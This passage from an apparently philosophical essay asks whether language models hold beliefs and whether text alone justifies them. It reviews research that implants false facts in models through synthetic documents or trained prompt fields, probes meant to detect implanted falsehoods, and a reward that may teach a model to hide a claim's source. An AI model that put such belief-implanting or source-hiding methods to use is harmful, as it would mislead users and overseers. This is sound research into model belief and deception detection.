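For the third test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using 200 ordinary true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts. When they applied the probe to the implanted facts, it usually classified the false claim as true and the correct claim as false, except for the least plausible facts. It did the same for prompted models, which suggests that this test is too easy to pass.

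They therefore made a harder test with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate truth from implanted falsehood, holding out one fact at a time for testing. The probes recognised most of the false facts, but failed on all of those about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about events shortly before. No single direction separated those false facts from what the model had genuinely learned.

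Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than normal web pages do, and one feature the probes relied on seemed to respond to how unusual a statement was. A model might represent a claim as unusual without disbelieving it, just as a person can find a fact astonishing and still believe it.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that a model can gain something that behaves like a belief from reading text. The implanted facts did reasonably well on use and carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English. Haller and colleagues' result for translated sentences therefore looks less damaging, since a model may apply a fact in another language even if a probe can't find a clean separation there.

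But all of those documents were written to mislead. Models learned plausible falsehoods by the same process that teaches them facts, and a notice at the top of each document saying it was false made little difference except for the most absurd claims. It also mattered little whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), how stable a model's belief is across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from. A deeply held belief can therefore be false, or lack what philosophers call safety, which requires that the same method could not easily have led to a false belief.

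### The role-play objection

A sceptic can reply that the trained models were only acting. A model that plays its part well could also answer indirect questions and resist an argument. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* applies this worry equally to implanted beliefs and to any others, because researchers check both with similar methods.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model that hadn't been trained on a false fact to pretend it was true. The model did well on direct questions, so such questions aren't enough to distinguish pretence from belief. It did worse when it was also told to examine its own reasoning, and it often stopped pretending when the false answer would do someone real harm. In those harmful situations, models trained on documents kept to the false claim much more often, at least for subtle errors and events from before the end of the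 training data. This is evidence that they weren't pretending in the same way, but the test relies on models dropping a role to prevent harm, and some may not.

Evidence in the conversation had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, trained models often accepted it. The original model also gave up real knowledge when the search returned the false account. Readiness to follow a web page therefore does not prove that the implanted beliefs were shallow, since the same test would count against most of what models learn in ordinary training.

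In a follow-up study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested whether prompting could do better. They trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. They put a labelled field before each document that stated the fact. They wanted the model to believe whatever they later put in that field, including facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as a success only if the model relied on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it.

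On simple questions about new facts, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always added that the fact came from its instructions. After training on 100 facts, the success rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and rates were lower on two public collections. So prompting can produce something more like belief, but only in a model already trained to respond this way. Even then, when a user said that reliable sources stated the opposite, the trained model abandoned the fact more often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

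Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised some scores, but they warn that it may only have taught the model not to mention the source. They also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model read a false fact in the field. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, even before the extra rewards. This is useful evidence against pretence, though a model might represent doubt in a form that the method can't translate into words.

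They also found that, with the older method, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. An implanted belief may therefore seem deep partly because the model has become worse at telling fact from fiction in general. Slocum and colleagues did not design their tests to measure this broader effect.

### The model's belief or the character's

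A belief expressed in a language model's story may belong to a character rather than to the model. When Darwin's potatoes stayed hard after boiling in the Andes, his companions blamed the new pot. The real cause was the thin air, which lowers the boiling point of water. A model writing a story about them should have them blame the pot, but it will write a better story if it also keeps track of the real cause, because the potatoes should stay hard in any open pot at that height. Any belief about the thin air would belong to the model.

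The assistant that answers a user's questions is also, in a sense, a character, one that post-training has made the default. Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representation as mainly about the underlying model and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot. If belief requires both representation and dispositions to act, it is reasonable to attribute a belief to the model when the same internal state affects how many characters behave, and to one character alone when the state affects only that character's behavior.

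One of Slocum and colleagues' experiments shows that training can produce the second kind. They trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted those facts. They suspect that the training changed only how the model plays a role.

The main experiments, however, suggest that the belief belongs to the underlying model. The model learned the false facts from news reports and textbook passages, which are not in the assistant's voice, yet the assistant relied on those facts when it estimated budgets. The information evidently carried over from one kind of writing to another. The evidence is still incomplete, because the experiments mostly tested the default assistant. A better test would have the same model write many characters, including some who deny the fact, and check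 whether it still keeps track of the fact while writing their denials.

Facts that a model learns only from its prompt are different, because they don't change its weights and the next conversation starts without them. If the assistant believes such a fact at all, it believes it for only one conversation.

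## Whether testimony alone can justify a belief

If a text-only model believes that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz than at sea level, it does so because people wrote it down. Most people who believe it have no better basis. Philosophers use *testimony* for anything a person says or writes that others may take as a report of how things are, and they disagree about when it justifies a belief. Most recent writing on AI and testimony, including *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), is about when people may trust AI systems, not whether a system is justified in believing what people wrote.

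*The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), a doctoral thesis, repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga. One person knows the shape of Australia's east and west coasts, another knows the north and south coasts, and by telling each other they both learn the shape of the whole. Philosophers designed their theories of testimony for hearers like these, who can also go and look at a coast. Like Izzy, who knows about the world only from text, a text-only model has never looked at anything, which makes it a harder case.

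### Hume's demand for independent evidence

*Reductionists* hold that testimony justifies a belief only with support from perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that our confidence in witnesses comes only from observing "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the modern version of reductionism. A hearer needs positive reasons to think that the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater, which is a reason for doubt that nothing else she knows answers. Reductionists worry that a weaker rule would permit gullibility, such as believing an anonymous blogger merely because one has heard nothing against him.

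*Global* reductionists ask for reasons to trust testimony in general. Their view seems to rule out a text-only model completely:

1. A hearer is justified in believing a report only if she has good reason, independent of testimony, to think that reports are generally true.
2. To get such a reason, she has to compare some reports with the facts in another way.
3. A text-only model can compare reports only with other reports.
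4. So a text-only model is not justified in believing any report.

C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that people can't complete this comparison either. To check whether Alice told the truth, I might ask Bill, and then I might need Carly to vouch for Bill. Eventually I would have to go back to Alice or find another witness. Nobody has time to check a fair sample of claims in history, medicine and biology for herself. Coady rejects premise 1 because it would mean that people are rarely justified in believing what others tell them.

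Coady's objection removes an argument against the model, but it doesn't put the model on the same footing as people. A person can't check every report she hears against the facts, but she can check some. If a friend says he has a new puppy, she can visit him and see it. If she hears that potatoes cook more slowly at high altitude, she can time them on a trip to La Paz. A reductionist could therefore require only a small sample of checked reports, a standard that most people would meet and the model would not. The objection helps the model only if it shows that hearers need no independent checks, and it doesn't show that.

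### Judging one speaker at a time

Elizabeth Fricker's *local* reductionism asks for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. She thinks it is a mistake to assess testimony in general, since most people are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. As DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, Fricker wants the hearer to look for the best explanation of the speaker's statement. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the friend may be joking, delusional, or right. The hearer should believe the friend only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent on the subject.

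Language models also have some basis for treating a naturalist's log differently from an advertisement for a miracle cure, because knowing who is writing and why makes it easier to predict how a page continues. But they learned from other texts that naturalists take measurements and advertisers exaggerate. These reasons rest on testimony, so they don't meet the reductionist's condition.

People may also fail to meet local reductionism's demand for evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger or the local habits. Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism by arguing that the situation itself gives her evidence. She has presumably asked for directions before and arrived where she wanted to go, an experience a text-only model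 lacks. Critics also cite psychological research suggesting that people are bad at detecting lies. If local reductionism were right, this would mean that people have much less justification for their beliefs than they suppose. Some psychologists dispute that research.

### Trust as the starting point

*Non-reductionists* hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they saw more reports confirmed. In fact, small children trust the most and become more cautious with experience. Reid concluded that we are naturally disposed to believe others and to tell the truth.

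Pretraining produces something like the trust Reid describes, because it raises the probability the model assigns to whatever the writer wrote, but it would do the same with a corpus of lies. On Reid's account, trust is reasonable because speakers are mostly honest, but nothing in the training procedure ensures that the writers were.

Tyler Burge defends trust on more abstract grounds. According to his *Acceptance Principle*, a person is entitled to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, and Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, describe the reasoning behind it, which is roughly as follows:

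1. An intelligible message is, unless something suggests otherwise, a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is, unless something suggests otherwise, a source of truth.
3. So a hearer may accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true, unless something suggests otherwise.

This argument doesn't depend on sight or hearing, so it seems that it might apply to a text-only model. Its second premise is doubtful, because a rational person can have good reasons to lie. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but argues that Burge has not shown that it follows from the nature of reason alone. The principle may depend on contingent facts about how people live together. The first premise is also less secure than it was when Burge published the argument in 1993. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles, and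 it is disputed whether those articles have a rational source.

Burge also requires that the hearer's capacity for taking in testimony be reliable in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which the capacity formed. Someone who grew up among honest people and then moves to a town full of liars is still entitled to believe them until she has a reason for suspicion. By analogy, a model trained on honest writing might be entitled to believe a forged document that a user shows it. A model trained only on propaganda would have no such entitlement, because its capacity would never have been reliable. So even on this lenient view, the model's justification depends on the quality of its corpus, and therefore on how reliable learning from that corpus is.

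Coady has another argument for trusting testimony. Children learn what words mean partly by matching what people say with what they can see. If most reports were false, nobody could work out what the words meant, so a community with a working language must make mostly true reports. A text-only model learned its language without any such matching, and it could have learned to continue false reports just as fluently. The argument still indirectly supports the model's trust in its corpus, since the people who wrote the corpus did learn to speak this way. But it mostly supports reports about ordinary things a learner can see, such as dogs and rain, and hardly applies to reports about air pressure.

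Jennifer Lackey's example of the alien diary is closer to the model's situation. Aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten several of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt it, but she doesn't know whether aliens keep honest diaries or write fiction, or whether they use these words as we do. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook. Christopher Green replies with an example of a person who suddenly finds herself in a strange place, looking through what seems to be a window. It could be a screen showing a magnified image of something far away, yet we would let her believe what she sees without proof that it isn't a screen.

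A language model is trained on millions of texts, and many of them discuss the others. Some explain what a novel is, and some identify hoaxes. This gives the model better grounds for belief than someone who finds a single diary, though all the texts come from the same world, which the model has never observed directly.

### Whether hearing is itself evidence

In 1993 Burge also claimed that perception sometimes contributes nothing to justifying beliefs based on testimony. We have to hear or see the words, but on his view this only makes understanding possible, much as a diagram can help someone grasp a theorem without being part of the proof. If he were right, lacking senses would not weaken a hearer's justification in such cases.

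Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, show what is wrong with the comparison. Suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben later gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation. He is no longer justified in believing that the sign is there. But someone who discovers that she hallucinated the diagram for Pythagoras' theorem can still rely on the proof. So Ben's justification includes the fact that Mary told him about the sign, which he knows by hearing her. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge had changed his mind by 2011 and held that justification from testimony always depends partly on experience.

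When a user gives a model an article, the model has some equivalent of hearing, because the words are in its prompt and it can refer back to them. Pretraining, by contrast, changes the weights and usually leaves no record of who said what. Ben might also forget that Mary told him about the stop sign, and most philosophers would say his belief is still justified. But he once understood that Mary was telling him something, and he believed her. Pretraining has no obvious equivalent of that moment, since it makes the same small adjustment to the weights whether the next word comes from a report, a joke or a novel. Reynolds concludes that a text-trained model inherits the products of testimony without being a normal hearer. Principles about when to accept an assertion therefore apply more naturally to what a model reads in its prompt than to what it learned in pretraining.

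### Noticing reasons for doubt

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer loses the right to believe testimony when she has an undefeated defeater. Some, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require her to be alert to defeaters that might turn up. Lackey's story of Quinn shows why. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn, who has no reason to doubt this, is right to believe it. But Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying.

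Training on documents can make a model behave much like Quinn. Slocum and colleagues' models mostly believed even documents labelled as false, though such a label is about as plain a defeater as a document can carry. Models seem to do better with text in their prompts, where the original model in Sutradhar and Roger's study was much warier of false claims.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives a simple formula for how much this alertness is worth. He designed it for people reading a chatbot's answers, but it applies to any hearer. Suppose a source is right with probability a, and the hearer correctly recognises a claim as true or false with probability b. If she believes only the claims that seem true to her, the share of her beliefs that are true is

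ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a hearer judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the hearer accepts are true (0.54/0.58). Quinn believes everything he is told, so with the same source only 60% of his beliefs would be true. As Iizuka notes, a hearer detects signs that go along with truth rather than truth itself. A text-only model has only the signs in the text, so it is likely to accept a falsehood written in the style of a good textbook.

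A hearer doesn't need senses to deal with defeaters, though. In an example of Malmgren's, Professor X tells her that he has proved a theorem, and Professor Y tells her that X is highly unreliable. Later she catches Y spreading lies to discredit X, so she can believe the theorem again. A model could follow a similar dispute in a collection of letters. But Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of testimony better than who said something or what counts against it. If he is right, a model could retain a claim after training but not its retraction.

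### The comparison with small children

The best-known objection to reductionism is that it implies young children can't have justified beliefs based on testimony. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm many of her parents' reports, but she surely learns from them. If a child can have justified beliefs without independent evidence that the sources are reliable, perhaps a text-only model can too.

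Fricker answers with a hybrid view, in which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but children, who are still learning how the world works, may simply trust it. This exemption makes sense partly because it is temporary, since children will soon be able to test what people told them. Even if pretraining is like childhood, the exemption is harder to extend to a text-only model, which finishes pretraining with no more access to the world than it had at the start.

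Lackey's own hybrid view requires that the speaker's statements actually be reliable and that the hearer have some independent reasons, but only enough to make her trust not irrational. A child can meet this requirement more easily. Psychologists such as Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris have found that preschool children would rather learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly. The children can tell who has done so because they can see that the thing someone has just called a shoe is a ball. Since they have more than testimony to rely on, the objection from childhood supports the case for a text-only model less than it first seems to.

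It also causes trouble for non-reductionists who require alertness to defeaters, because very young children may lack this alertness. Those who drop the requirement to include infants make it easier for a model to qualify too, but they then have to explain what is wrong with Quinn.

### Whether the chain must begin with knowledge

Many philosophers compare testimony with memory. On the *transmission view*, I can't learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it, just as I can't remember something I never knew. This would be a serious problem for a model, since many of the people who wrote its training text were repeating things they didn't understand or believe.

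Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher called Stella. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it herself. The pupils believe her and seem to acquire knowledge that she lacks. In another case, an optometrist wrongly warns Persia that eye drops have made her vision unreliable. She ignores him and correctly believes that she sees a badger in the car park. The warning should have made her doubt this, but her friend Fred, who hasn't heard it, can still learn about the badger from her. A report doesn't always include the reasons to doubt it. Fred lost nothing by missing the warning, because it was wrong, but a model may also miss a warning that was correct.

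A defender of transmission can say that Stella's pupils got their knowledge from the biologists and that Stella only passed it on. Lackey's case of Bertha blocks that reply. Whenever Bertha sees a deer, brain damage makes her believe it is a horse. Further damage makes her lie about wild animals, and her lie is that she saw a deer. She is the only witness, so nobody in the chain knows that there was a deer, yet her statements are reliable. Lackey holds that a hearer with no reason for suspicion can learn from them. The hearer isn't just lucky that the two faults cancel out, because the faults are stable and Bertha would go on being right about deer.

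Burge at first required knowledge somewhere in the chain of testimony. Graham reports that Burge later dropped this requirement, but still required the chain as a whole to be a good route to the truth. That seems the right condition for a model. Suppose a computer program produces a table of the boiling point of water in 10,000 villages, calculated from their altitudes. Perhaps nobody has ever read the entry for a particular village, let alone believed it, but the table is a good source because people tested the formula against measurements. By contrast, no measurement supports the claim that we use only ten per cent of our brains, however many sincere people have repeated it.

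A hearer also probably doesn't inherit the speaker's evidence. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone robbed a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did it. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing that, but if you had inherited all their evidence, it would conflict. A model's corpus contains many writers who agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons, and the example suggests the model could still be justified in accepting the conclusion.

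### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that these theories overlook the relation between speaker and listener. On their *assurance view*, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you her word, much as in a promise, which gives you a reason to believe her. They distinguish this reason from evidence. An assurance must be deliberate, whereas your fingerprint in the shop is evidence that you were there even if you left it by accident. On Hinchman's account, the speaker must intend to give a particular listener a reason to believe her, and the listener must recognise that intention.

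De Saussure presumably wrote for readers interested in mountains. Like almost every other writer in the corpus, he gave no assurance to a language model. If justification from testimony depends on assurance, a text-only model gets hardly any such justification from pretraining.

The usual reply to the assurance view is about eavesdroppers. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend telling you about the ice cream shop. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend addressed only you, but it is hard to see how your belief could be better justified than Evelyn's. The same problem arises with written records. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* gives the example of an astronomer who notes in her diary, for her own use, that it was too cloudy to see anything on 25 January. Months later, another astronomer finds the diary and believes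 it. Historians working in archives regularly rely on writing like this. The assurance view may explain why you, unlike Evelyn, can feel let down if your friend was wrong, but it doesn't show that you have better grounds for your belief.

So the model isn't disqualified just because nobody was talking to it. However, Evelyn already knows your friend, and the second astronomer knows what clouds are like, but the model resembles an eavesdropper who has never met any of the speakers or seen anything they are talking about.

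### A hearer that can also reason

For claims about texts, a text-only model is more like an observer than a hearer, because when it has the text, it can check the claim against it and not only against other reports. For example, if a critic quotes the first sentence of a novel, a model that has the novel can compare the quotation with the book.

A model can also check some claims by reasoning. In one of Graham's examples, Sally tells Rick that 65,537 is a prime number. If it weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is just over 256. Rick can therefore check the claim by dividing 65,537 by each of the 54 primes below 256, and so can a model. In another example, Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas. Rachel could check this by looking at some koalas, but not by reasoning alone.

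People learn arithmetic from teachers, but they don't take the teacher's word for every sum they do afterwards. In the same way, a model that learned arithmetic from text doesn't necessarily rely on testimony when it calculates. A proof suggested by Christensen and Kornblith's diagram would still hold if the diagram were a hallucination. Similarly, a correct division doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever taught the method. It is harder to tell whether a model has done the division, because 65,537 is a famous prime and the model may be repeating what it read. A less familiar number would make a better test.

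Reasoning also helps with physical facts, because it can expose contradictions. For example, one school at 614 feet reported to the Bolivian expedition that water boiled at 106 °C, but by Davidson's rule of thumb it should boil at about 99.4 °C at that height. A model can work out without a thermometer that the school's reading is probably a mistake, or that something unusual happened in its pot. The model has then found a defeater for the reading by itself.

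This partly meets the reductionist's demand. If every calculation in a physics textbook comes out right, the model has a reason to trust the textbook that doesn't depend on testimony. But this reason supports the author's algebra better than her measurements, because someone can be careful with equations and careless with a thermometer, and a fraud can get the sums right. Fricker gives much the same reason against lumping all testimony together. Consistency checks can also miss errors that the sources share. If every early traveller's thermometer had read two degrees too high, the rule of thumb and the figure for La Paz would still agree. Reynolds points out that proof and formal checking can correct errors without perception, but his examples are from mathematics and logic, where there is nothing to perceive.

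Being able to check a claim is also different from believing it because one has checked it, as with Ingrid and the black cat. Pretraining adjusts the weights without first testing the claims in the text. Until it does the division, a model may believe that 65,537 is prime only because people wrote so. Even then, it will lose the result when the conversation ends unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. With La Paz, the model can reason from the low air pressure to the lower boiling point, but it has to take the air pressure from somebody who measured it.

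## How training weighs sources that disagree

A model trained on human text usually has many sources for a fact, and they often disagree. Davidson's rule of thumb and the US Department of Agriculture's give nearly the same boiling point for La Paz, while two schools at almost the same altitude sent the Bolivian expedition readings 7 °C apart. When two figures agree, they support each other if two people measured the effect separately, but the second figure adds no evidence if one person copied the other.

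### What agreement is worth

Suppose a reader has never heard that altitude affects cooking and thinks there is only a 1% chance that it does. She then reads a traveller's complaint that his potatoes stayed hard in the mountains. Old potatoes or a weak fire could also explain this, so say that the complaint is three times as likely if altitude matters as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by that ratio for each independent report:

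posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Her odds start at 1 to 99. Each independent report triples them, so five travellers who know nothing of each other raise them to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. If four of the five copied the first, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

Real writers often fall between these two cases. Suppose an independent traveller complains 60% of the time if altitude matters and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and each writer after the first has a 50% chance of having copied the first complaint. A later complaint has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if altitude matters and 0.6 if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.33. Five complaints raise the reader's probability that altitude matters to only about 9%, so even partial copying removes most of the value of agreement.

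The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result about voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes between two options when voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Most Americans in Pew's survey didn't know about the effect of altitude, so the majority of a large jury of randomly chosen Americans would almost never be right about it. Independence is also rare in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace it with a weaker assumption and prove that large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

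The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a similar argument about witnesses that the philosopher C. I. Lewis made in 1946. A lying or mistaken witness could tell any of a huge number of stories. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same one, the best explanation is usually that it is true. Lewis compares chance agreement to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles.

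The argument depends on there being many possible wrong answers. Imagine a crime with 100 suspects, and witnesses who each know the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise name a suspect at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is about 11%. If three witnesses independently name him, it is about 95%. With two suspects, three such witnesses would raise the probability from 50% to only about 65%, because witnesses who were guessing would often agree by chance.

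Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among witnesses could establish a story even if no witness had any credibility alone. Lewis had denied this, and Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. In the formula above, a worthless report has a ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier proof of the same kind, now thinks the usual definition of independence is wrong.

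Witnesses can also tell different parts of a story that fit together well. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that, under any measure of coherence, the more coherent of two stories is not always the more probable, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and partly credible. They found pairs of three-part stories where the witnesses' reliability determines which story is more probable, so no ranking by coherence alone can be right in every case. Olsson proved a similar result by another method. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, however, the more coherent story was usually also the more probable, so coherence has some use as a sign of truth, though it is fallible.

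### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Pretraining adjusts the weights the same way whether a page is an independent report or a copy. But a model might come to favour true claims if they are easier to predict than false ones.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models that he trained from scratch on mathematics. His main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each of which appeared twice, once with correct working and once with a mistake. In one version the mistakes were random. In another, all the mistakes in a given type of problem followed one false rule. He then compared the probability that a model gave the correct answer with the total for that answer and every mistake his program could have generated:

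share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only reproduced how often it had seen each answer would score 50%.

| Number of weights | Correct share, random mistakes | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

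The two largest models had a newer design, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they had not seen. At 86 million weights, the correct answer had a modest advantage over random mistakes, and a second corpus gave almost the same figure, 59.4%. Against a single false rule, models of every size gave the correct answer no advantage. Some scores were slightly below 50% because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The very low scores in the first column are also partly an artefact, since the smallest model gave correct answers only 64.1% of the probability even on a related corpus with no mistakes.

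Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer. On that test, the model with 86 million weights ranked the correct answer higher 87.4% of the time, but the test is misleading because a model can do well by merely copying how often each answer appears in its corpus. Suppose half of a corpus gives the right answer to a question, and the other half is split evenly among 12 wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and about 4% to each wrong one, so the right answer wins every comparison.

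A model that gives its likeliest answer will still be right whenever the errors are scattered across enough different wrong answers, for the same reason that Lewis's witnesses are believable when they agree. When Krestnikov had his models write out solutions, those with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of problems after training with random mistakes and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

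Krestnikov at first explained the preference for truth by compression, arguing that one true rule takes less space to store than a separate mistake for every problem. He has withdrawn his claim to have measured this because neither of his two experiments held up. In one, he drew the mistakes from several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the score on the misleading test from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share stayed at 48%. In the other, he gave a single false rule more and more constants to store, which should have made it harder to compress, but the correct answer's share did not rise.

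The simplest rule in that experiment, which had only one constant, is an exception to the main result. Although the rule was perfectly consistent, the correct answer received 55.6% of the probability when compared with the rule's answer. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation of why that would matter.

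The predictability of the mistakes seems to matter more than the length of the rule. When the choice of wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, the correct answer's share fell to 43–45% in the larger models. These models may have shifted towards the false system or only become less sure of the right answer. Frequency also matters. When a consistent false rule outnumbered the truth by 60 to 40, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, rising to 90% at 80 to 20.

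The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced every "France" in Wikipedia paragraphs with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the originals slightly less than half the time.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. An important difference between his corpora and real ones is that his false rules conflicted only with the correct answers to the same kind of problem. This makes them more like the false claim about a vote in Kansas that Slocum and colleagues easily implanted than like the false physics in the same study, which conflicted with much else the model had read.

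### Learning which sources to trust

Careful readers give more weight to sources that have been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag, the reliable one, always matched the answers, and statements with the other never did.

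The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, using the same tags but no questions. When they later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better for those introduced with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference, so the model must have carried over something it learned about the tags in the first round. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size.

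When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, statements with a brand-new tag unexpectedly worked even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to trust a good one.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect but found that it hardly mattered which institutions their documents cited. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the implanted belief on some tests, though it also made the documents vaguer. Making the documents consistent with one another and having them state the false claim directly strengthened the belief much more.

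With the amount of training held constant, repeating a smaller set of documents many times also implanted plausible claims about as well as using 40,000 different ones. The repeats had this effect even though a careful reader would get no new evidence from rereading a document. Repetition worked less well for implausible claims. Belief in one of them fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000.

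These two studies are compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the training text showed that one tag went with errors. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same false claim, so training on them gave the model no new evidence about which institutions to believe. A model may be able to learn a source's track record from many clear examples and still give little weight to a famous name.

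### A weighted vote over documents

When a model answers a question without writing out any reasoning, we can picture the answer as a weighted vote among its training documents. Documents that resemble the question count for more, and post-training gives extra weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. Suppose four textbooks say that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz, and six forum posts say it boils at 100 °C everywhere. If all ten count equally, the true answer gets 40% of the vote. If each textbook counts three times as much as a post, the true answer gets 12 votes out of 18, or 67%.

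The picture is only approximate, since models can also do sums that no document contains. But it explains how a model can give a better answer than most of the people who wrote about a subject, even without checking the evidence.

For the weights to favour the truth, a model needs some way to recognise truthful writers. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models group writers into *personas*, clusters of writers who share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that has grouped the BBC with the *New York Times* could then use what it has learned about one to predict the other.

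To test this, they took Alpaca, a small model from 2023, and trained it further on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. On unrelated questions of the same kind, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers reduced the rate to 10% or less, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. A model can't learn about the climate from the fact that blood type has no influence on personality, so the training seems to have changed which kind of writer the model imitated. But many of the test questions rest on a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned that "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, it improved only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

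Joshi and colleagues also trained very small models on equations by invented writers. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some writers were truthful about nearly every operation, the model correctly predicted that a similar writer would also be truthful about an operation it had never seen that writer use. When each writer was truthful about different operations, the model had no truthful group to learn from, and it predicted falsehoods even from the most truthful new writer, because the most similar writer in its training data was wrong about that operation. In the version with a truthful group, probes could usually recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever writer it was imitating. A model may therefore compute the true answer even when it writes a false one.

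Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features define the truthful group, so its members may share little more than a formal style.

### Misconceptions, propaganda and copies

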